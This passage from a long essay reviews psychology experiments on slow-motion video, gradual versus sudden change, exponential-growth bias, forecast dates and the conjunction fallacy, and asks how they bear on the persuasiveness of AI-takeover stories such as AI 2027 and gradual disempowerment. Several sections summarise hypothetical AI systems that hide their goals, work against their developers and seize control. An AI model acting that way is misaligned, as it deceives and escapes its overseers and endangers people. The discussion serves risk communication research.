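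Viewers' estimates of the speed also had little relation to their estimates of the original duration. In slow motion, the correlation was 0.21 for typed answers, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation, and there was no clear relationship for key presses. Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, had also found no relationship between judgements of speed and duration, though only 12 people provided usable data in their first experiment. Most viewers of slow motion don't seem to estimate how much the footage was slowed and divide its duration by that factor. Telling them the factor may help because it prompts them to do the calculation at all.

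### Referees and stick figures

Under football's rules for video review, officials should use slow motion for facts, such as where two players made contact, and normal speed to judge how intense a foul was. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) found that referees chose more severe punishments after slow-motion replays, especially for high-impact tackles. The researchers didn't ask about intent directly.

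Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, tested whether slow motion changes officials' judgements of intent. Their participants were 80 of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions. Each official judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues, some at normal speed, some at quarter speed and some at both. They called the contact deliberate 56.3 percent of the time after watching only normal speed and 53.8 percent after watching only slow motion. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the intent effect, in which slow motion makes actions seem more deliberate. When officials saw both speeds, the order made no clear difference to their judgements of intent.

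Slow motion did change the officials' decisions in another way, making incidents that had earned a red card in the real match look worse and those that had earned a yellow card look milder. Mather and Breivik suggest slow motion may therefore help officials tell serious fouls from moderate ones. I doubt it helped much, because the officials agreed with a panel of senior referees 55.4 percent of the time in slow motion and 55.0 percent at normal speed.

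The study's design may do more than expertise to explain why the officials didn't show the bias, since the referees who gave harsher punishments in the 2018 study were also experts. Every clip lasted six seconds, so a slow clip showed only a second and a half of play and left out most of the build-up. Officials also had to choose between "deliberate" and "not deliberate", which would hide a small shift that a ten-point scale might detect. The football experiment by Caruso and colleagues used a single tackle. If slow motion makes some fouls look worse and others milder, the result of such an experiment depends on which tackle the researchers chose.

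The newest experiments support the intent effect. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) reports four experiments with 380 people in total. The first three used clips lasting between half a second and two seconds, in which stick figures committed fouls or attacked each other with an axe or a gun. The last used real sports footage. In every experiment except the first, perceived intent rose steadily as the video slowed. According to the abstract, adding bystanders' reactions to the scene altered the effect, but crowd noise made no difference to perceived intent.

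The stick-figure experiment is a slightly odd test because an animated attack has no true speed, so a viewer who thinks a slower figure had more time to plan isn't making a mistake. The experiment with real footage doesn't have this problem.

Slow motion probably makes ordinary viewers see somewhat more intent in a violent act, and warning them about this doesn't reliably prevent it. The effect is small for any one viewer and may disappear or reverse for particular incidents. The real footage in these experiments was slowed only about two to four times, while Critch's subway film was most likely slowed around fifty times.

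### Speed and the appearance of a mind

An older set of experiments is closer to Critch's argument because it concerns whether we think something has a mind at all. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, suspected that people see more mind in things that move at about human speed. They first asked 240 people to rate how fast animals, plants and a rock moved and how much of a mind each appeared to have. The closer an animal's speed seemed to a human's, the more mind people thought it had. An animal's brain weight didn't predict the ratings.

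That could have many causes, since people already have opinions about sloths and houseflies. So the researchers showed 63 students films of robots, toy figures and simple animated shapes at three speeds. The students saw the most mind at the speed closest to human movement. They saw the least at the fastest speed, perhaps because very quick movements look automatic.

The pattern also held for people. In the next experiment, 49 students watched pedestrians walk slowly, normally or quickly along the same street, with no change in playback speed. They rated the person walking at normal speed as more intelligent and competent, and as more clearly having a mind. However, a later attempt that kept walkers within the normal range of human speeds did not find the effect.

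In the last experiment, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street and eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but depending on the version, the animated people behind it moved at the same pace, about three times slower or about three times faster. The students saw more mind in the blob when the people moved at its pace, and less when the people were slow, which made the blob look fast. This result was borderline, as chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about one time in twenty.

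Morewedge and colleagues suggest that we try to work out what something is thinking when doing so is useful. It isn't much use with a rock, because we can just walk around it, or with something far too fast to catch or avoid, because it might be better to play dead or run away.

Another explanation is that viewers simply prefer people who walk at a normal speed. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) found that viewers attributed more good mental traits and fewer bad ones to people walking at an average speed than to slow or fast walkers. If viewers had only seen less mind in the slow and fast walkers, they should have attributed fewer bad traits to them as well.

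This research seems to conflict with the courtroom studies, because slowing a robot down makes it look less like it has a mind, whereas slowing a gunman down makes his act look more intentional. The explanation may be that people see minds most easily in things moving at an ordinary human pace. A shot or a tackle is much faster than most of what people do, so slowing it two or four times brings it closer to that pace, though slowing it fifty times would take it well past. Someone waiting on a platform is already moving slowly, so any slowing makes them look less like a person going about their business. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tests the same action at speeds from normal down to a fiftieth of normal.

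### From the courtroom to the subway platform

None of these researchers asked viewers about AI, so everything below is inference. The people in slow motion also have different roles, since court footage shows the defendant and Critch's demonstration shows the potential victims, seen from where the machine would be.

If the intent effect carried over directly, the passengers would seem more deliberate and appear to have plenty of time to act. That would work against Critch, who wants his listeners to feel that humans would barely have time to move. But the effect may be weak here, because people waiting for a train aren't doing much that could be called intentional or accidental. It would matter more in a film about the people who build AI. Slowed footage of an executive approving the release of a dangerous system might make the decision look more calculated. Viewers might then blame the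 company more without thinking a catastrophe any more likely.

The duration research suggests that viewers will underestimate how much the film has been slowed. If they misjudged the subway film by the same proportion as the people who watched the dice and the teapot, 54-fold slow motion would feel about 39-fold. This extrapolates far beyond the original result, which came from clips slowed only 2.3 times. Readers who believed Critch's figure of 100 would have overestimated the slowing instead.

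Going by the basketball experiment, viewers might get the arithmetic right when a film is accurately labelled and still keep the impression it gave them. They could know that the camera created the stillness and still come away feeling that people are helpless. A presenter would therefore need to be honest about the footage and also check that viewers hadn't treated that feeling as evidence.

The research on minds gives Critch more support. If people who move unusually slowly seem to have less of a mind, then slowed passengers might look a bit like plants, which would help viewers imagine how a fast machine could disregard them. The slowing might also make viewers care less about the passengers, which could work against a warning about human extinction.

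A footnote reports a small piece of evidence against this. Before the blob experiment, the researchers asked 32 people about the animated humans in the background. People noticed that the humans in the slow version were slow, but thought they had as much of a mind as those in the other versions. With only about eleven people per version, the researchers could have missed any difference that wasn't large. Still, viewers who know they are looking at humans may assume that those humans have minds, whatever their speed.

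Slowed footage might also make the AI seem to have less of a mind. The closest thing in this research to a fast AI among slow humans is the blob that moved faster than the slow people around it, and it seemed less conscious and intelligent than the blob that moved at their pace. A viewer who pictures the AI as a separate thing darting between the passengers may therefore see it as mindless. I can't tell whether that would make it more or less frightening. Some people would worry more about a process that nobody can reason with, while others would decide that something without a mind can't plan a takeover.

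But there is no machine in Magyar's film. Viewers watch from the camera's position, where the machine would be, and they presumably have no doubts about their own minds. None of these experiments asked people to imagine being the fast observer. The mock jurors also watched slowed people through a camera, but they were thinking about the gunman, whereas Critch's listeners think about a fast observer because he has just told them to.

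## Sudden or gradual, soon or distant: how the timing of events affects concern

The playback-speed experiments concern a few seconds of action, whereas a story about AI usually covers months or decades.

People notice a sudden change easily because they can compare the day after with the day before. During a slow change they compare this year with last year, find little difference, and come to treat the new conditions as normal. Climate researchers call this the "boiling frog" effect, after the tale of a frog that stays in a pan because the water heats slowly. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues) cites a survey in which many Floridians failed to detect a five-year rise in temperature. Their politics and personal beliefs affected their perception of risk more than the actual temperatures did.

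An accelerating change looks slow for most of its course, so people who project it forward in a straight line are surprised near the end.

### A lake that stops freezing

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether the way a graph displays a slow trend affects how serious the trend seems to people. They invented a town where people skate on the lake in winter, and randomly assigned 799 Americans to see a graph of either the town's average winter temperature or simply whether the lake froze, for each year from 1939 to 2019.

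The researchers made the graphs in pairs, and the two graphs in each pair had equally strong trends. In one pair, the correlation between the year and the outcome was 0.47. At that correlation, the lake's chance of freezing falls steadily from about 90 percent to about 10 percent over the eighty years, and the temperature rises by about 1.6 standard deviations. Neither graph contained a sudden break.

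After exclusions, 766 people rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake graph and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although only the temperature group had seen any temperatures.

The result held up in a replication with 440 people and in another experiment that added a trend line to the temperature graph. It also appeared with real records from five lakes, where the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. The final version came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

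Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. In a second experiment, they asked 392 people whether they saw a point where the pattern broke. Seventy-three percent of those shown the lake graph said yes, compared with 56 percent of those shown the temperature graph. A statistical model for finding such breaks also identified particular years more clearly in the lake data. Temperatures fluctuate from year to year, so a few warm winters can pass for ordinary variation, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by several ice-free ones looks like a permanent change.

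People who saw a break rated the impact higher than people who didn't (7.65 versus 6.7). This is weaker evidence than the main result, because people already alarmed about the climate may be more likely to see a break.

People may also have had a sensible reason to give the lake graph a higher rating. It showed a consequence, since a lake that doesn't freeze means no skating, whereas with the temperature graph people had to work out for themselves whether a few degrees mattered. The researchers checked this with 200 more people by relabelling the lake graph "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The new labels made some difference when the trend was unclear but little when it was obvious, so the consequence probably explains part of the effect.

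These experiments compared two displays of the same slow change, rather than a town that warmed quickly with one that warmed slowly. Writers about AI face a similar choice of display. A writer could say that the share of a company's decisions made by software rose from 10 to 90 percent over twenty years, or could report, for each year, whether a human had approved the budget. If the Princeton result carries over to AI, the second version would worry readers more, and some of them would remember a turning point that the writer never described.

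### One step at a time

Liu and colleagues point out that their participants saw all eighty years at once, whereas people living through a change experience it gradually. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, ran an experiment closer to that gradual experience, though about politics rather than AI. Yeung asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a state governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor then violated democratic principles step by step, and at several points respondents said whether they would vote to remove him.

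Yeung varied the order of the violations. Governors who started with the mildest violations and worked up to the worst stayed in office longer than those who committed the same ones in reverse order.

Respondents who faced an escalating governor had seen only mild offences at first, so they had less reason to act. This could explain their slow response without a boiling frog effect, in which gradual change lulls people. If smooth escalation had lulled them, an erratic pattern should have alarmed them sooner, but governors who mixed mild and severe violations in no clear order seemed to get away with it about as well as those who escalated. Most respondents also eventually voted to remove the governor, even though he was on their side. The experiment suggests that people react late, rather than never, to a threat that starts small.

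### Growth that speeds up

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every four months. In a year it doubles three times, so it grows eightfold:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Someone who watches only the first four months of a measure that doubles every four months sees it go from 1 to 2. If they expect it to gain another 1 every four months, they will predict 4 at the end of the year, when the true figure is 8, and 7 after two years, when the true figure is 64. Low readings are just as misleading about how soon the measure will reach a level that would frighten people. Two years before it reaches that level, it is at less than 2 percent of it, and with four months to go it is still only halfway.

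Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. In late March 2020, Schonger and Sele measured it in 459 students at Swiss universities, none of whom studied science or engineering (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Schools and most shops in Switzerland had closed because of COVID-19, so the students had good reason to take the question seriously. They read that 974 people in a country had a disease and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day, and were asked how many would have it in 30 days.

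The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. A student who worked out the first day's increase (about 253 people) and added it thirty times would have said about 8,600, so the typical guess was far closer to this linear estimate than to the correct answer. The researchers asked the students not to use calculators because they wanted to measure intuition.

A second group, chosen at random, read that cases doubled every three days, which describes the same growth. Their median guess was 256,000, which was much closer but still a quarter of the true figure. Two more groups were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, and the median answer in both was 30 days, which is correct. People who knew about the bias were still prone to it.

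Students also underestimated how many cases slowing the disease would prevent. Measures that cut daily growth from 26 to 9 percent would have prevented about 986,000 cases in 30 days, but the median guess was 8,600. When asked instead how much time the measures would gain, students gave median answers of 50 and 60 days, and the correct answer was 50. People who want to slow AI development might therefore do better to explain how many months a slowdown would gain than how much less capable the systems would be at the end of it. This assumes that AI growth is exponential and that people misjudge it as they misjudge epidemics, but neither experiment nor theory guarantees these assumptions.

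Correcting people's underestimates of exponential growth can change what they want done. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, gave American participants the current number of infections and told them it doubled every three days. Half estimated the number 15 days later directly, while the other half worked up to it in three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher. That group also supported social distancing and a lockdown more, though the evidence for this difference was not overwhelming (*p* = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so the intermediate steps must have made the difference.

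A scenario that moves forward month by month, as AI 2027 does, takes readers through similar steps. It might raise their concern by correcting their arithmetic, which would be a legitimate way to persuade them.

Lammers and colleagues gave people a growth rate from recent data, and Schonger and Sele stated one as part of the puzzle, but someone writing an AI scenario has to choose a growth rate and defend it. Epidemics slow down when there are fewer people left to infect, and AI progress could slow down for lack of chips, electricity or useful data. A reader who expects less growth than the scenario shows may be underestimating exponential growth, or may understand the calculation and doubt that the doubling will continue.

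### 2026, 2030 or 2060

Campaigners often assume that people will worry more about a danger if they hear that it is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this for the danger of losing a job to AI, rather than for the danger of losing control of the future.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and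 a universal basic income.

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer dates generally did not increase worry or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, reading a forecast slightly raised concern about unemployment but did not affect policy views. In separate comparisons with the control group, only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. This is odd, because many respondents will have retired by then. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 easier to believe.

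A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not show that distant dates worry people more, because the two averages could be nearly the same. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them would need to be around 0.11 SD to be statistically significant. The study can therefore rule out a large effect of nearness on worry about jobs, but not a very small one.

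Menon and Zhang also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people trusted the forecasts, or whether beliefs about AI's economic costs and benefits affected the answers. They couldn't follow the same people over time either. The survey is from early 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now, so a forecast for 2030 may sound more believable today than it did then.

An earlier date can make a forecast more urgent but less believable. A reader who gives the 2026 forecast a 10% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 60% chance could reasonably worry more about the later date. This loss of credibility matters even more for an AI takeover, which many people already find harder to believe than job losses. Moving a takeover from 2060 to 2028 makes it more urgent only for readers who still believe it, and some may stop believing it because of the change.

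So the evidence here gives little support to the simple claim that a nearer date creates urgency. A date is also only one part of psychological distance, and personalised stories like those *The As-If Machine* (2026) examines are meant to reduce that distance in other ways.

### Two ways to lose control

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive" because it involves a sudden event from which humanity cannot recover. In a typical version, an AI system quickly becomes far more capable, hides its goals, and then acts before anyone can respond. Yudkowsky's story about the slow aliens, who lose control of their world in three of their days, follows this pattern. Readers can identify a culprit and the moment when everything changed.

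*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual loss of human control. It starts from the observation that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. As AI does more of the work, these reasons get weaker. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits could come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

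Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI plots anything, because it pushes both companies and countries to act without waiting for people. As people get more of their news, entertainment and even friendship from AI, they also lose influence over their own culture. Using one institution to protect another can also backfire. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens become more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less.

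This could look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve. People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every job, so workers who judged the danger by their pay would think things were going well until the collapse began. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy is very rich.

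Kulveit and colleagues think people might let this happen because companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios are too passive because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the political movements and conflicts that would counteract it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a healthy bank.

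The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and argue that AI-run policing could prevent it. Yeung's experiment gives some support to both sides. Most respondents eventually turned against a governor from their own party, as Jedlička would expect, but they always had a recall vote available. Reacting late is much worse if people have lost the means to react by then. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this concern about armed forces, where people might give up authority before anyone noticed they were losing it.

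No published experiment appears to have compared the concern of people who read about a fast AI takeover with that of people who read about a slow one. The closest substitute is a study about dictatorship. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the System*, randomly assigned 1,175 Hungarian adults to one of three short sets of readings. The first described authoritarian rule building up through small legal changes. The second described early signs that an authoritarian regime is weakening and may suddenly fall, such as defections by powerful insiders. The third was unrelated to politics.

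Afterwards, everyone judged statements typical of an authoritarian leader. People who had read the story about cracks agreed with the statements less and found them more threatening than the control group did. The gradual story had weaker and less consistent effects, although the researchers had predicted that it would make people more sensitive to the statements than the story about cracks would.

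The stories differed in much more than pace, so this result can't be attributed to sudden change alone. One story was about a growing danger, the other about a danger that people might escape. Readers may have responded to the hope, or to the pleasure of seeing a regime in trouble. An equivalent pair of AI stories would describe a slow loss of control and the sudden failure of an AI system that already held power, but hardly anyone writes the second kind.

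Any prediction about the two AI depictions must therefore be inferred from studies of other subjects. An abrupt takeover would probably alarm readers who believed it more than a gradual one would, because they could see exactly what had changed. But it would be difficult to make believable, since someone who projects AI progress in a straight line will find a sudden leap in ability absurd, especially if the story sets it two years from now. Showing the stages in between should help correct the straight-line projection, as it did with the virus.

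The gradual version would probably seem more plausible at each step and less alarming overall. Its early stages resemble things that already happen. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found people asking AI to script personal decisions and apparently following the script word for word. Conversations with the potential for this kind of disempowerment also became more common over time in user feedback data, though the researchers couldn't determine why. Individuals depending on a chatbot is far from a society losing control, but a writer could start the story with such cases without inventing anything.

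Readers of a gradual scenario can get through fifty years in an evening and compare the last page with the first, so unlike the people in it, they have little time to get used to the changes. This should reduce the boiling frog effect, though people in the Princeton experiments saw the whole trend at once and still found the smooth temperature graph less serious. A writer could probably partly offset this by marking clear thresholds, such as the last year in which a human judge decided a criminal case.

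Support for action could follow a different pattern from worry. A sudden takeover can only be prevented, not stopped once it begins, and most readers have no influence over the laboratories where it would start. In the gradual scenario, employers, voters and legislators make many decisions along the way, so ordinary people have more chances to intervene. That scenario could still discourage them, since Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

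## How a detailed story changes probability estimates

Any story about an AI takeover, sudden or gradual, needs details such as which company builds the system, in what year, and who fails to switch it off. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

This follows from a basic rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which events A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so A and B together can't be more likely than A. If the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 is 10 percent, the chance of a takeover by 2040 that starts in a military laboratory is at most 10 percent. Hardly anyone disputes this when they see the two claims side by side, but in ordinary life people usually hear only one of them.

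### The flood and the earthquake

For a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of various events in the coming year. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged a California earthquake that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The first group's average estimate was 2.2 percent and the second group's was 3.1 percent, although a flood in California is also a flood in North America.

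Professionals also rated detailed scenarios as more likely than the single events they contained. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them working analysts, judged events involving the superpowers or the oil market. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Participants gave a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance by itself and a 0.36 percent chance when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

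Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a huge drop in consumption already thinks of high prices. An invasion of Poland was a less obvious cause. Mentioning a cause seems to raise people's estimates most when it is plausible and they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

An added detail also has to look like a cause to make a story seem more likely. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 percent of students wrongly thought "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" was more probable than "he has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to an unrelated man, only 29 percent made the equivalent mistake. So a writer probably can't make a takeover seem more likely by describing what the server room looks like. Mentioning a stolen password would work better, because it could help cause the takeover.

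In the forecasting studies, each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and we can't tell from the averages which group was wrong. The people who judged the earthquake flood may have overrated its probability, or those who judged floods in general may have underrated theirs because they didn't think of earthquakes. The same ambiguity would arise if the two groups were judging an AI takeover.

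Some critics think people take "probable" to mean something like "believable", in which case preferring the better story is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman answered this well with a bet that didn't mention probability. They offered students $25 if the sequence of colours they chose came up when they rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer one.

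The wording still matters a great deal. In another version of the heart attack question, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. When the question was phrased as "how many of the 100 participants", 25 percent made this error, and 11 percent did when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes the long dispute over what this means, in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases can disappear when questions use frequencies. Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach but less for the attempt to discredit the original findings. Either way, the practical lesson for someone running a survey about AI is to ask in how many of 100 possible futures something happens.

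### Picturing the outcome

Picturing a story's outcome may also affect readers' estimates. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people shortly before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each candidate's victory seemed more likely to the people who had imagined it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same for events such as being arrested. They also tested whether imagining an outcome affects a real decision. Residents of Tempe, Arizona, either heard about the benefits of cable television or imagined themselves enjoying them. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 percent of the second. However, imagining a pleasant evening at home may have made people want cable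 without changing their probability estimates.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who also tried to imagine them thought they were more likely to catch the disease if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard.

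Most people find an AI takeover hard to imagine, like the inflamed liver. A campaigner who tells a sceptic to "just imagine" one might therefore lower the sceptic's estimate of its probability, because the sceptic tries, fails and concludes that it couldn't happen. A film could prevent this by showing the takeover, so that the sceptic doesn't have to imagine it unaided. However, the participants in these studies weren't judging AI.

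These experiments are old and fairly small, and direct replications are scarce. In a follow-up that limits Carroll's result, Levi and Pryor (1987) had people imagine the outcome of a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Imagining reasons for a candidate to win changed people's estimates of his chances, but picturing the victory without reasons did not. This fits the flood study, where the added detail was a cause of the flood. If the same holds for AI, an explanation of how a machine escaped would affect probability estimates more than a shot of a burning city.

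### Breaking an event into cases

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

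*s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Unpacking a description, by naming some of the cases it covers, usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose a listener's support is 1 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 9 for "it doesn't", so the listener estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If hearing about three routes to catastrophe raises its support to 2, the estimate becomes 2 ÷ 11, or 18 percent, though the event is the same.

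In one of their studies, students estimated that 58 percent of deaths were from natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent. But Sloman and colleagues (2004) later showed that naming unusual cases can lower an estimate, so explaining AI risk mainly through bizarre examples may make people think it less likely than giving no examples would.

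Detailed scenarios can distort experts' probability estimates too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios about the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might break away. As the experts considered the different outcomes and the more specific ways each could come about, they gave substantial probabilities to more and more of them, until their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have led them to give each scenario too much credence.

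An expert who estimates the probabilities of several mutually exclusive futures can at least correct a total that exceeds 100 percent. If five futures get 40, 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the total is 140 percent. Dividing each estimate by 1.4 gives about 29, 21, 21, 14 and 14 percent, which add up to 100 apart from rounding. These estimates are consistent, but they could all still be wrong. Someone who has read only one scenario has no other estimates to add to theirs, so they won't notice that it is too high.

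### One story, ten routes

Suppose a takeover story has six steps, and each is 80 percent likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Every step sounds likely, so 26 percent may feel low. Now suppose that there are instead ten independent routes to a takeover, each with a chance of only 3 percent. The chance that at least one happens is one minus the chance that none does:

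1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

Each of these routes sounds far-fetched, so 26 percent may feel high. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who judge by scenarios rate an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

Suppose a campaigner tells someone a convincing story about one of the ten routes. The listener gives that route a 12 percent chance, four times the true figure. Since no other route comes to mind, the listener also gives 12 percent as the chance of any takeover, which is less than half the true figure. The listener now overestimates the route in the story but still underestimates the total. Then the listener finds a flaw in the story and lowers the estimate to zero. Even without that route, the correct total is 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24 percent. Critch's listeners may have made the same mistake when they found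 a fix for one story and stopped worrying.

The example assumes that the routes are independent, and real ones probably aren't. Suppose that all ten require AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours, which has a one in five chance, and that each route then has a 15 percent chance. Each route is still 3 percent likely overall, but the total is only

0.2 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 0.16

In that case, how far the total falls depends heavily on what the listener refutes. Showing that one stolen password wouldn't have worked lowers it only from 16 to 15 percent, while showing that AI systems won't have conflicting goals lowers it to zero, and the listener would be right to stop worrying about all ten.

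Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also mislead people by making an estimate too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, they gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, but he won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone thought at the start, so Silver should have given the later stages better odds. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic can make almost any forecast look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, especially if the steps don't all have to happen. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs, since six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, while six at 70 percent give 12 percent.

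### One path through 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to describe a single path in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style. The story is told mostly month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that automate its own research, China steals one of them, and the race between the United States and China tightens. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

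The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill most people with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and aims for accurate prediction, but it also calls the task impossible. Its authors wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. About 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result.

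Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked Lifland why a forecast would have two endings. Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted to show what success might look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They had also tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on two or three months being enough to make the AI safe, but they couldn't make the politics realistic. Their difficulty may mean that such an ending is unlikely, or only that five people had trouble imagining how it could happen.

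The two endings share everything up to the vote, including the date, the theft and the speed at which AI improves, so they cover far fewer possible futures than two independent scenarios would. A reader who thinks AI research will take ten years longer to automate than it does in the story has reason to doubt both endings.

Lifland also explained why the authors didn't just pick the likeliest event at every point. Suppose there's a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every time. But over five years the chance of at least one such event is

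1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84

A story in which every month is a likely one would itself be unlikely, because it would contain far too few shocks. Lifland thought AI 2027 should perhaps have included more of them, but admitted that each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack. He and his coauthors made themselves choose one specific possibility for the AIs' goals, and he recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

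*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that detail is worth this drawback because it exposes gaps in vague plans. It gives an example from the group's work on a later scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause. They realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they had to go back and add a programme to develop it. A general call for a treaty could have left that gap unnoticed.

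The same essay acknowledges that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and that it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It adds that people who work out a scenario in great detail may overestimate its probability because it has become so easy to imagine. The group's remedies are footnotes, outside reviewers and more scenarios.

Other scenarios have been slow to appear, even though the authors offered prizes for them, and Lifland told Filan that this had disappointed him. Those that exist include *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, whose author spent three days on it to encourage others to try. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Such a set makes it harder to treat one path as the only possible future, but Tetlock's findings about experts suggest that readers could then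 overestimate the probability of all five.

### The dates

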